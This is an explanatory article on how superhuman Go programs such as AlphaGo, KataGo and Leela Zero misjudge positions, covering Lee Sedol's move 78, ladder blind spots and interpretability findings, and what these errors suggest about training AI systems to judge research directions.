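# Confident misjudgments by superhuman Go programs and what they imply for learned research judgment

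## What does a Go value network predict, and what counts as a confident misjudgment?

Go is a board game in which two players each try to control more of the board than the other. The best Go programs had stalled at the level of strong amateurs for years until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). Later programs are much stronger. Each uses a neural network to estimate who will win from a given position, and on average its estimates are better than any human's. In a few kinds of position, however, the network rates the wrong player as almost certain to win. These errors matter outside Go because people hope to train AI systems to make similar estimates about which research directions will succeed, before anyone has done the work.

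### The game

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and stones never move after that. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and each empty point next to the group is one of its liberties. Diagonal neighbours do not count. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A lone stone in the middle has four liberties, so four enemy stones capture it, while a long group may have a dozen liberties or more.

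Much of the skill lies in knowing early which groups will survive. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent could capture it only by filling both eyes at once, which is impossible. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is dead. Its stones may stay on the board for the rest of the game, because the opponent can capture them at any time. When two opposing groups without two eyes are in contact, the one that runs out of liberties first is usually captured.

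The game ends when both players pass in succession. According to notes from the University of Alberta, a player scores one point for each of their stones and one for each empty point that reaches only their colour. White typically gets 7.5 extra points for moving second. Under this scoring, losing a 30-stone group changes the margin by at least 60 points. Most games between good players are far closer than that, so misjudging whether a big group will survive normally means misjudging who will win.

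Human players stop early, once they agree on which groups are dead. Programs need stricter rules, and most use a set by John Tromp and Bill Taylor, which Tromp presents in *The game of Go*. Under these rules, all stones still on the board at the end count for their owner, even if human players would agree they are dead. A computer can therefore score any finished game without judgment.

### Two networks and a search

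Every Go position is a win for one side under perfect play, but nobody can compute which. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 turns per game, so an exhaustive search would have to cover about 250 to the power of 150 lines of play. AlphaGo reduces this search with two networks.

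The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, which guides where the search looks first. The value network takes the same input and outputs a single number, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Adding 1 to this number and halving the result gives the chance of winning. AlphaGo resigned when its overall evaluation fell below −0.8, which is a 10% chance. In an interview with Patel, *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program, compared the value network to a strong player who looks at the board for a few seconds and knows the game is lost, without playing out the remaining hundred moves.

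The program uses both networks in a tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one step at a time. Each step starts at the current position and follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The value network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. After thousands of steps, the program plays the move it has visited most. The 2016 AlphaGo averaged the value network's evaluation with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game, but later programs dropped the playouts.

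At each branch the search follows the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions searched so far after the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from the current position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. The score is therefore an estimated value plus a bonus proportional to the policy's probability.

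Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 for Lee Sedol's move 78, the move behind AlphaGo's only loss in the match. With AlphaGo's constant of 5, an unvisited move with that probability has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.05, after 10,000 visits to the position, and 5 × 0.0001 × 1,000, or 0.5, after 1,000,000 visits. Since Q runs from −1 to +1, these bonuses are worth 2.5 and 25 percentage points of winning chance. A search a hundred times as big makes the bonus only ten times as big because N is under a square root. If some other move looks better by more than the bonus, the search doesn't try the unlikely move.

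It is at a further disadvantage if it comes several moves down the tree, because N counts only visits to the position where the choice comes up, and that position gets a small share of the total. The first visit also doubles the denominator, which halves the bonus, and sets Q to the value network's output for the new position. If that output is poor, N has to grow fourfold before the bonus returns to its previous size.

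The settings differ between programs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives a constant of 1.1 for KataGo, the open-source program that features in most later research on these failures. KataGo also starts an unvisited move at up to 0.2 below the average value of the position. With those settings, the 1-in-10,000 move gets a bonus of 0.11 after a million visits, and it would need about 3.3 million for the bonus alone to make up the 0.2. Because √N grows without bound, an unlimited search would eventually try every legal move with nonzero probability, but real searches stop far short of that.

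### What the label records

A Go value network learns to predict the label attached to each position in its training data. That label is the result of a game that copies of the program played against each other from that position, because nobody knows the true winner.

Silver and colleagues explicitly treat the network's output as an approximation to the average result when one fixed policy plays both sides, and that average as an approximation to the result under perfect play. More data and a bigger network improve only the first approximation. The second fails wherever both copies of the policy make the same mistake.

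Suppose White can kill a large black group with one odd-looking move, but the program never plays that move for White. Black keeps the group in 1,000 self-play games from positions like this and wins 990 of them. A perfectly trained value network then gives Black a 99% chance of winning. That forecast is right for self-play, but Black's chance is close to zero against an opponent who knows the move.

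The way the training games are made affects what the network learns. For the version in the 2016 paper, the team generated 30 million games. In each, a policy imitating human players made the moves up to a random point, the program played one random legal move, and a stronger policy finished the game for both sides without search. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set. The team had first trained the network on complete human games, but it memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones, on a scale where always answering "even" would score 1. With one position per self-play game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

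Later versions learned from better games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, reports that the value network AlphaGo used against Lee Sedol learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from games in which each side ran 1,600 search steps per move. Stronger players make fewer shared mistakes, so the label is more accurate, although it is still the result of a game between copies of the same program.

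### Nearly ideal training

Few settings are better than Go for learning to judge. The program has the complete, exact rules, so it can work out the consequences of any move without error. Every finished game has a definite winner, so no human opinion enters the label, and nobody has to wait years to learn whether a judgment was sound. The program can also generate as many games as computing time allows. Starting from random moves, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run and 29 million in a longer run of about 40 days. KataGo reached superhuman strength with 4.2 million.

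The designers also took steps against the shared mistakes described above. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero replaces a quarter of the policy's probability at the current position with random noise, so that the search may try any legal move. KataGo does the same, but Wu noticed that a good move tried because of the noise might get a bad first evaluation, and the search would then drop it and leave it undiscovered. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on each move that has had any. The weakness still matters because it shows how a wrong value can persist when the search abandons the line of play that would have exposed it.

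"Nearly ideal" needs some qualification even for these programs. Wu points out that a whole game yields only one noisy, binary result, so the network has to learn from many games which part of the board decided them. AlphaGo Zero also resigned games that looked clearly lost, so its own evaluation supplied the training label for those games. As a check, the team played 10% of games to the end and set the threshold to keep wrong resignations under 5%. Here too, a resignation counted as wrong if the resigning copy of the program would have gone on to win.

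The AlphaGo of 2016 was further from the ideal because it began from human games. Its policy network learned from 29.4 million positions in about 160,000 games by strong players on KGS, an online Go server, and predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The team then improved a copy of that network through self-play. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the search worked better with the original. Silver and colleagues guess that this was because people consider a variety of good moves, while the improved network concentrates on a single best one. So P in AlphaGo's selection rule was roughly the probability that a strong human would play the move. The networks also received hand-made inputs, including whether a move would win or escape a ladder (a long forced chase across the board).

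A blind spot in AlphaGo Zero or KataGo would be stronger evidence about learned judgment in general than one in the 2016 program, because the later programs did not learn from human games. An error by the 2016 program could have been inherited from human habits, and a sceptic could reasonably expect it to disappear once the human games were removed. Dropping them did not reduce average strength, since AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

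### Telling the errors apart

When a Go program loses a won game, its value network may be wrong, giving Black a 97% chance of winning when White wins with correct play. Or its policy network may give the winning move so little probability that the search never reaches it, although the value network would have judged the resulting position correctly. To find out which, one can play the move by hand and rerun the evaluation. If the estimate jumps at once, the policy network kept the search from reaching the move. If it stays near 97% for the next ten or twenty moves while a capture becomes unavoidable, the value network is at fault.

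The policy and value networks are often both wrong for the same reason. If the policy never plays the killing move, the value network never trains on games in which that move works.

Ordinary mistakes are not confident misjudgments. Go is hard, so a program will sometimes output 55% for a position it should lose, or pick the second-best move in a complicated fight. About 45 of every 100 forecasts of 55% should fail. These mistakes need no special explanation, and stronger programs make fewer of them.

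A confident misjudgment is an evaluation near 0% or 100% that is wrong about who wins with correct play. A single lost game proves little, because a program whose 97% evaluations are accurate still loses 3 in 100 of those games. To establish a misjudgment, someone has to show that the position was lost, either by working out the fate of the decisive group exactly or by winning repeatedly from the side the program rated as hopeless. If the program makes the same misjudgment throughout a recognisable class of positions, it has a blind spot.

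Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a program has blind spots. Forecasters are usually tested for calibration, which means that events given a 99% chance should happen about 99% of the time. If a program makes 1,000 forecasts at 99%, one of them may come from a class of positions where its 99% forecasts never come true. About 989 of the other 999 will come true, so the overall success rate will be about 98.9%, very close to the forecast. Chance alone moves the count by about three in either direction, which hides the one missing success. It would take some 40,000 such forecasts to distinguish the shortfall clearly from chance, and even then the total wouldn't identify the positions responsible.

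The test may hide the error even more if the results come from self-play. Both copies share the error, so the doomed group survives and the bad forecast counts as a success. The average measures performance only on the mix of positions that occurred. An opponent who knows about the misjudged class can steer towards it in every game, so the program regularly faces positions that would otherwise be one in a thousand.

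### The same kind of prediction in research

Researchers use the phrase "research taste" for the ability to judge, before the work is done, which directions will prove worthwhile. This resembles what a value network does. Value functions, or running estimates of success, are also used outside board games. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the AI company SSI, said that a value function lets a system learn before the final result is in. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a system working on a mathematics or programming problem might conclude after a thousand steps that its direction is unpromising, and learn not to start that way next time. Sutskever expected value functions to become useful in training AI systems.

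In 2026 Jang rebuilt AlphaGo with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Jang told Patel that the two models were very good at running experiments and tuning settings, but weak at choosing the next experiment and at noticing that a whole line of work had stopped making sense. Jang thought that better models or purpose-built training might fix this, and suggested training models on Go research, because the strength of the resulting program is quick to check.

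A system trained this way might come to predict the worth of research directions better than most scientists do. It would have learned from the directions that people and programs actually pursued, much as a value network learns from the moves its copies played. If research taste is a learned prediction of this kind, its errors may follow the same pattern as in Go, and the system may be accurate on average but nearly certain of the wrong answer in certain classes of unfamiliar work.

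## What did AlphaGo get wrong after Lee Sedol's move 78?

AlphaGo led Lee Sedol 3–0 and had already won the match when game four began in Seoul on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo played Black. Lee took territory in the corners and along the edges, let AlphaGo build up the top and the centre, and planned to invade later, a strategy that Go players call amashi. The commentator Michael Redmond, a professional player, noted that Lee had been trying this since game two without success (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). For the first half of game four, the strategy seemed to be failing again. Then Lee played move 78, and AlphaGo answered badly and resigned about a hundred moves later.

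### The wedge

Players name each point by a column letter (skipping I) and a row number counted from the bottom. Before move 78, Black had stones at K11 and M11, part of a loose wall that closed off the centre from below. White's stones inside the wall had no sure way out. If they died, Black would have a large territory there and very probably win the game.

Lee put a stone on L11, directly between the two black stones, a move called a wedge. The stone had two liberties, L10 below it and L12 above it, and it threatened to split the wall and let the white stones inside escape.

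AlphaGo replied at K10, which supported the stone at K11 but took neither of the wedge stone's liberties. White played M10, Black took the upper liberty at L12, and White cut at K12. Black captured the wedge stone with L10 at move 91, but that was too late to keep White in. The opening post of *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), a forum thread that began the same day, asked whether Black should have played L10 at move 79. That reply would have left the wedge stone with one liberty, forcing White to respond to the threat of capture at once.

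Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the mistake was on move 79 and that AlphaGo detected it only around move 87. In a further message, quoted by NPR (2016), he explained that he was referring to the output of the value network, which was about 70% at move 79 and then "dived on move 87". So the network still rated AlphaGo a clear favourite for about eight moves after what Hassabis identified as the mistake.

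An estimate of 70% is not near 100%, so game four does not strictly count as a confident misjudgment. The estimate also wasn't high for AlphaGo at that stage of a game. In game three, according to course notes from the University of Alberta, the program estimated its chances at 72% by move 48 and 84% by move 84. For game five, *Game 5*, a commentary by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat 5–0 in 2015, uses the program's own data and gives 76% at move 80 and 84% at move 90. The comparison is rough because these win rates may include the search results, while Hassabis quoted the value network alone. Game four stands out for how long the estimate took to fall.

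### The 1-in-10,000 figure

The policy network gave the wedge almost no chance of being played. The most direct source is Chris Maddison, a researcher who contributed to AlphaGo, who said in University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that the program had given move 78 a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Later in the forum thread about the wedge, a user called Uberdude recalled an interview in which Hassabis put it at less than 1 in 10,000. Neither statement names the policy network, but that is the part of AlphaGo that gives moves probabilities, so the figure very probably comes from there.

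The same figure also appears in accounts of game two, for AlphaGo's own move 37, which astonished the professionals. After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, and that Lee's move 78 in game four also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Both numbers may well have come from AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to imitate strong human players. AlphaGo's search chose move 37 despite its low probability, but AlphaGo had no good reply ready when Lee played move 78.

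A low probability therefore can't be the whole explanation for the loss. Maddison said that the search can overcome the policy network's human-like preferences if it discovers moves that lead to better outcomes. But a move has to score well when the search tries it. The value network still gave Black about a 70% chance of winning with the wedge already on the board, so trying the wedge once would have done little to make the search return to it. AlphaGo also had time to try it, because it kept searching while Lee was thinking. Even if the policy network had rated the wedge at 1 in 100, AlphaGo might have played the same way.

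The low probability probably did weaken AlphaGo's reply. When the opponent plays a move that the search has already studied, the program can reuse that analysis. Uberdude suggested that AlphaGo had almost nothing to reuse after the wedge, so its reading at move 79 was weaker than usual. Another user, yoyoma, pointed to a chart of thinking times on which AlphaGo spent its normal minute or so on the reply. A human player who meets a completely unexpected move usually stops to check what they have missed, but AlphaGo did not seem to allow any extra time for this.

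### Why the estimate stayed high

Lee's move in effect tested whether the error lay only in AlphaGo's policy network, which had neglected that move. If it had, the value network should have registered the danger once the stone was on the board, or at least after AlphaGo's bad reply at K10. By Hassabis's account, it did not register the danger at either point. KataGo's estimate also falls late when it loses to cyclic groups.

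Yoyoma concluded that thinking longer on move 79 would probably not have saved AlphaGo, because the problem lay too deep in the search tree. The next few moves support this: AlphaGo searched again on moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position two moves closer to the problem, but its estimate did not collapse until about move 87. AlphaGo took longer than usual on move 87, which yoyoma thought would fit a rule that allows extra time when the evaluation changes suddenly.

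Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main developers, discussed the loss in a lecture at a computer games conference in Leiden on 29 June 2016. Universiteit Leiden's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) covers the lecture but doesn't mention game four. In *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, wineandgolover reported what Huang said about the game, and yoyoma added notes from the video. Huang's slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. The first was a horizon effect, meaning the answer lay deeper in the tree than the search could reach. The second was that the value network was weak in such positions because it had seen too few similar ones in training.

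These two causes are compatible, and the second makes the first worse. The value network lets the search stop long before the end of the game, and a shallow search is enough when the network is accurate. But if the network misjudges an unfamiliar kind of position, the search has to look far enough ahead to reveal the damage, which may be many moves in a long fight.

AlphaGo also evaluated positions with quick playouts, which were no more reliable in such fights. According to the University of Alberta notes, playouts often give the wrong result when the winner has only one narrow line of correct moves, because the fast, weak policy that chooses the moves strays from it. In their example from Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, a strong program ran 17,500 playouts and gave the side to move a 53% chance of winning in a position where every move loses.

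The same notes describe a similar failure by Deep Zen Go in a November 2016 game against Cho Chikun, a former world number one. At move 137 the program, playing White, estimated its chance of winning at 64% and counted a large white group on the right as alive. Its playouts had missed Cho's best sequences. The estimate had fallen to 48% after move 164, Cho cut at move 167, and the group was dead. The program's operator resigned for it.

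### Does move 78 work?

Professionals praised the wedge extravagantly. Gu Li, one of the best players in the world, called it a "divine move". In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's running report on the match, Redmond calls the move "really brilliant" and says that it enabled Lee to win. A day later, Redmond had gone through the game carefully and, Garlock reports, was now convinced that the move didn't work.

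Black's reply at L10 seems to defeat move 78. Apetresc suggested that White could then get no more than a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and must make a threat elsewhere before each recapture. Black had many threats near N8, so White would be unlikely to win the ko. But L10 was hard to find. Another user reported that An Younggil, a professional following the game, had not seen it, and Solomon noted that Gu Li and Ke Jie had discussed move 78 in their broadcasts without covering L10.

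Analysis by later programs supports the sceptics. Huang said in Leiden that the latest version of AlphaGo answered move 78 correctly. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a computer review of the game, found that KataGo, playing Black, would keep a comfortable lead. This isn't proof, because programs can misjudge exactly this sort of position, but people who read out the variations by hand reached the same conclusion within a day.

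A single informal experiment from 2018 suggests that the mistake was not just a habit AlphaGo picked up from human games. *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (Uberdude, 2018) quotes a user who had Leela Zero, an open-source program, play both sides from the position after move 78. Leela Zero learned entirely from self-play, yet its first replies as Black matched AlphaGo's.

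If L10 keeps Black ahead, it is harder to say what AlphaGo got wrong. Assuming best play, a 70% forecast for Black after the wedge was then not too high, and may have been too low. It was also not absurd to give a low probability to a move that fails against the right answer. Lee's move was still a good choice because every other move seemed to lose. Solomon denied that the wedge was a bluff and thought it was both the best move available and the one most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong.

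The evaluation was still wrong for someone relying on it to predict whether AlphaGo would win. Even in a winning position, a 70% estimate is accurate only if the program can find the winning moves about that often, and AlphaGo did not find L10. A forum user in the 2016 thread said that if Lee had played the same moves again, the computer would probably have repeated its replies and made the same mistake. If so, its real chance after move 78, against an opponent who knew how to continue, was far below 70%.

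The self-play labels could easily have hidden this error. If AlphaGo also missed the follow-up at M10 and K12 when it played White, the network's 70% might have been a fair forecast of how the program would do against itself.

After K10, which Hassabis identified as the mistake, it is much harder to defend the estimate as correct under best play. It is still uncertain exactly when Black's position became lost. An Younggil placed the final losing move as late as 105, and other commentary puts Lee ahead only from around move 92. If these assessments are right, Black still had chances during the eight moves before the estimate fell, and the value network was overrating a difficult position rather than failing to recognize a lost one.

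### AlphaGo's play after move 87

AlphaGo's play deteriorated once the estimate had fallen. Between moves 87 and 101 it extended a row of stones along the ninth line from Q9 to the right-hand edge, and White had an adequate answer each time. At move 97 it played C4, between two white stones in the lower left corner. White replied at C5 and captured the stone 41 moves later. Apetresc complained that the program had thrown away all its aji, the possibilities in a position that a player normally saves for later.

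AlphaGo was trained only to win. Irpan (2016) had pointed this out after game two, when the program puzzled commentators by giving up points while it was ahead. A game program maximises its chance of victory regardless of the margin, so it will trade a big lead for a smaller and safer one. When it is behind, losing by two points counts the same as losing by fifty.

Suppose Black is three points behind late in the game. A sensible endgame move keeps the margin at three and wins perhaps 5% of the time in the search. A reckless move gains a lot unless White answers at one particular point. If White misses that point in 15% of the simulated lines, the reckless move scores 15% and the program plays it. A professional sees the answer immediately, and Black is now six points behind. Sensible moves then win even less often in the search, so the program plays another reckless one. After the game,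 9to5Google similarly explained that a losing AlphaGo is pushed towards moves that work unless the opponent finds the exact right point.

This explanation does not fit some of the bad moves, such as throwing away useful threats, which gains nothing even against a careless opponent. A likely reason for these moves is that once every option scores close to zero, the differences between the scores are mostly noise from the networks and playouts, but the program still plays the highest-scoring move. Some earlier Go programs used dynamic komi to avoid this, but AlphaGo did not. Dynamic komi adds a few imaginary points to the program's side, so that the position is scored as close again and good moves score visibly better than bad ones.

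A human in AlphaGo's place would have had a real chance of winning. A mailing-list post, *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast*, guessed that Lee led by only two to five points. Lee had also used up his two hours of main time and two of his three overtime periods, so he had to play every remaining move within a minute. The post argued that a top professional would have complicated the game and set Lee one or two hard problems. AlphaGo's estimates ignored the clock and assumed an opponent who might overlook an obvious reply, which Lee was unlikely to do.

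The collapse reveals little about the misjudgment, because the value network already rated Black's position as bad when the strange moves began. AlphaGo made the mistake that needs explaining earlier, while its moves still looked normal.

### How much one game can show

DeepMind's researchers had no settled explanation at the time. According to The Korea Times (2017), Hassabis said right after the game that AlphaGo had thought it was doing very well in the middle of the game, and that the team was not yet sure what had happened. Maddison said it was hard to tell which weakness had led to the loss. More than three months later, Huang's slide still listed the causes as questions.

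Outsiders have little to check these accounts against. AlphaGo's networks were never public, and the 70% reading comes from a short message rather than a move-by-move table of evaluations. Such records did exist, according to a student who attended a talk in March 2016 by David Silver, the program's lead researcher. In a post that the Korean site 세상의모든계산기 (2016) copied, the student described slides showing how AlphaGo's estimates had changed during each game. But outsiders can't run the program to find out what the value network would have given after L10, or how many visits the wedge received before Lee played it.

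One game also can't establish a blind spot, which requires the same error across a recognisable class of positions. A contributor to the chess forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* proposed such a class, arguing that in both games four and five AlphaGo had misread races to capture that ran for 10 to 12 moves with only one correct move at each step. Crazy Stone, another program that relied on tree search, made serious mistakes at the same points.

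Fan's data make game five a doubtful second case. AlphaGo let one of its groups die there, and Fan calls the choice foolish if the goal is to find the best move. But AlphaGo's win rate hardly changed, Fan found no sign of the confusion seen in game four, and the program went on to win. It may have judged correctly that it could lose the group and still win.

The success of Huang's repair still does not show which of his two causes was the real one. Yoyoma's impression from the lecture was that the team had mostly just trained the program more, which could have improved the policy network, the value network or both. The repair also concerns a position that the developers already knew about. Someone in the Leiden audience asked how many more holes like this one AlphaGo's network contained. DeepMind's programmers had said after the game that they were not good enough at Go to find its weaknesses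 themselves, and players outside the company could not look for them until comparable programs became public.

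## Why are ladders hard for Go networks?

By 2018 outsiders could download programs about as strong as AlphaGo and look for mistakes in them. They repeatedly found that the programs misjudged ladders, the long forced chases that human players learn about almost as soon as they know the rules. Ladders are a cleaner test than move 78 because anyone can check whether the program was right by playing out the moves.

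### A ladder move by move

In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the forum user xela set up two positions that show how a ladder works. In the first, Black has a stone on F4, near the lower left corner, with white stones to its left and below it. White plays G4, which leaves the black stone with one liberty, F5, and threatens to capture it.

Black can try to run by playing F5, which gives the two black stones two liberties, F6 and G5. White takes F6, so Black has to play G5, which again gives the group two liberties, G6 and H5. White takes H5, Black runs to G6, White takes G7 and Black runs to H6. The front of the chain now looks as it did four moves earlier, but one point further up and to the right. Black never gets more than two liberties, and White always takes one of them.

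The chase crosses the board this way until Black reaches Q15 on move 42. White answers at Q16, next to a white stone already on R16, which leaves Black's 22 stones with one liberty. Extending once more doesn't save them, so White captures them all. If the upper right corner had been empty, the chain would have run into the edge of the board and been captured there.

In the second position, the stones at the lower left are the same, but Black holds the upper right corner with stones on Q16 and R17. The first 41 moves can go as before. Then Black's move at Q15 connects to the stone on Q16, which gives the group four liberties. White can't capture it and is left with weak stones on both sides of the chain. For example, a black move at J5 threatens to capture the white stones on H5 and J6 at the same time. So White should start the ladder only in the first position, and the stone that decides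 this, on Q16, is twelve rows away from F4.

### Easy for beginners, hard for networks

Once a beginner notices that the pattern repeats, they can run a finger along the diagonal to see what the chain will hit, without working out each move. Some players use a shortcut called the rule of six, which is that only stones inside a diagonal band six points wide affect a simple ladder. One of them mentioned it in MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*.

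A Go network has to learn something similar from game results, and its design makes this awkward. These programs use convolutional networks, whose layers update each point on the board from the points right around it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) explains that Leela Zero has two such layers in each block, so information travels at most two points per block. Information about a stone twelve rows away therefore takes at least six blocks to arrive. The network needs that information because the stones around F4 look the same whether the ladder works or not.

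Tree search has trouble following a ladder, even though a ladder has almost no branches, because it spreads its visits over many moves at every step. Facebook AI (2019), whose researchers built the program ELF OpenGo, pointed out that even if each correct move has a high probability, the probability of picking all of them in a long sequence is low. Wu notes that when moves have equal values, visits divide roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. In that case, if the policy network gives the right move 90% at each of the 42 steps after G4, about 1 visit in 80 follows the ladder to Q16. At 80% per step, about 1 in 12,000 does.

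In practice, the search relies on the value network to predict the outcome partway through the ladder, so a wrong prediction can stop the search before it reaches the stone that decides whether the ladder works.

### The record from AlphaGo to ELF OpenGo

The 2016 version of AlphaGo didn't have to learn ladders because its hand-made inputs already included them. A small search routine worked out the ladders in advance, and the results took up two of the 48 planes of information about each position.

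AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, received only the positions of the stones, recent moves and whose turn it was. A contributor to MikeKyle's thread explained that DeepMind wanted to show that a program could reach the top without hand-made inputs. Silver and colleagues reported that it quickly gained a good understanding of openings, life and death, capturing races and other standard concepts, but they were surprised that it understood ladders only "much later in training". The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributed the delay to the program having to experiment with moves because it could not extrapolate a simple repeating pattern as people do.

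Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) made the most careful early measurements with *ELF OpenGo*, a public reimplementation of the same method. An early version beat four top professionals 20–0, but its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly during those games, when the professionals gained an advantage they couldn't hold. The team lists ladders among the weaknesses behind these drops.

The team then collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, took the decisive position from each, and added its rotations and reflections. They tested successive networks from a new training run of 20 million self-play games on these positions. The rate of ladder mistakes fluctuated throughout, but it generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed constant. It rose after the team cut the learning rate, then fell again. The program still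 made ladder mistakes late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits made them less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and fall back on memorising specific situations. Facebook AI similarly thought that each extra length of ladder probably needed extra training. The test didn't compare ladders of different lengths, so these were guesses. The team also chose difficult positions, so the test doesn't show how often ladders make the program lose a normal game. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as an example of the flaws in such programs, but it relies on these 2019 results.

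### Leela Zero stops halfway

In tests from around 2020, xela gave the two positions to seven Leela Zero networks of different ages and sizes, with 2,000 visits per search. All but the oldest handled the working ladder correctly. These are the results for the broken ladder, where White's move at G4 is a mistake and the other moves in the last column are acceptable:

| Network | Blocks | Policy probability of G4 | Visits to G4 | Move chosen |
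|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 29% | 239 | C3 |
| 57 | 5 | 57% | 494 | C3 |
| 91 | 6 | 54% | 494 | C6 |
| 116 | 10 | 47% | 1,852 | G4 |
| 157 | 15 | 93% | 1,983 | G4 |
| 173 | 20 | 82% | 1,943 | G4 |
| 258 | 40 | 3% | 4 | H3 |

Network 45 deserves little credit for choosing C3, because it also chose C3 when the ladder worked. Even when xela ran the search to a million visits in that position, C3 got 967,909 of them. Networks 57 and 91 did distinguish the two positions. They initially favored G4 but changed their choice after reading out the ladder.

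The next three networks were stronger players but got it wrong. Network 116's policy network gave Black's escape at F5 only a 6% probability, so the search spent just 34 visits on it. Those visits followed the chase for 21 moves, about halfway to Q16. At that point the value network gave White a 79% chance of winning, although the ladder was broken. This made running look hopeless for Black, so the search went back to lines in which Black abandons the stone.

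A network that is better on average lets the search skip more checking, but in this case that checking had saved the weaker networks from mistakes. Learned judgment in other areas could fail in the same way.

The value network could be wrong even at the end of a ladder. In one line of the working ladder, network 91 gave Black a 69% chance of winning when White could capture all 22 stones on the next move. Four visits of search lowered this to 17%, and after White played the capturing move, the network gave White a 100% chance.

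Network 258, with 40 blocks, rejected the broken ladder almost without search. Another user, Uberdude, suggested that it might have learned only that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black in this kind of ladder, in which case the bigger network had not solved the problem. One could test this by moving that stone one point at a time until it no longer broke the ladder, and checking whether the network's judgment changed at that point.

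The user ez4u tested the slightly later network 266, and the result supports the doubt. Starting from the working ladder, ez4u had Black answer G4 with P15, which puts a stone in the ladder's path and breaks it. Leela Zero's top choice was a nearby reply at Q14, which doesn't repair the ladder. After 1.3 million visits to that reply, the search had tried Black's escape at F5 only three times. When ez4u played the escape on the board, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 visits. Since the search recognized the problem once the escape had been played, the fault lay mainly with the policy network. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same situation in 252 visits.

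### The learning trap

Self-play doesn't reliably correct such errors, because its training labels don't reveal mistakes that both copies of the network share. One contributor to MikeKyle's thread, chut, called this the blind leading the blind. If both copies believe that every ladder works, Black gives up the stone even when the ladder is broken, and White's win seems to confirm the belief. If both believe that ladders usually fail, they avoid starting them, so they have few results to learn from.

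Programs of the time seem to have made both errors. Uberdude remembered that Leela Zero, around network 157, tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF OpenGo tended to treat them as failing. Another contributor, moha, recalled a period when Leela Zero alternated between the two, probably depending on whether ladders had mostly won or lost in the latest training games.

A program doesn't automatically see more failed ladder runs as it gets stronger. As xela noted, a good program rarely runs from a ladder that works, so once a run has begun in its games, continuing is usually right. The policy network then learns to keep running regardless of which stones are in the ladder's path.

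Moha was more optimistic about what networks can learn. A deep enough network could predict most ladders without search by comparing the nearest black and white stones along neighbouring diagonals. This takes a lot of training, because several layers have to work together to pass the information along, and small bugs or biases can disrupt the learning. Moha thought the original AlphaGo Zero had come closest. Its late progress and network 258's performance both fit this view. Programs can also get out of the trap, because random noise in self-play will sometimes start a ladder, and when a program plays one to the end, the capture or escape is unmistakable.

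The evidence supports moha's position on ordinary ladders, since more training and bigger networks helped a lot, though unevenly. But a network that predicts most ladders correctly can still fail on the rest, as network 266 did, and when its predictions are usually right, there is less reason to check them with search.

### What researchers found inside the networks

Du tested how the 40-block Leela Zero network judges ladders without search. The test set had 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether a stone blocked the ladder's path. The policy network gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked, so the network detects such stones.

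To find where the network carries information about whether a ladder is blocked, Du ran it on a clear board but replaced some of its internal values with those from the matching blocked board. If the output changes to what it would be for a blocked ladder, the replaced values carry that information. One channel, a grid with one number for each point on the board, mattered far more than the others. Replacing it in the first five blocks, 1,805 numbers in all, produced 79.9% of the full effect on the logarithm of the probability, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 6%.

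The judgment forms about as early as it can, given how fast information travels through the blocks. Du also found channels that seemed to simulate the ladder step by step, but they had no effect on the result. The network appears to use a simple rule about stones in the ladder's path, much as moha described, and it learned a separate version for each of the four diagonal directions.

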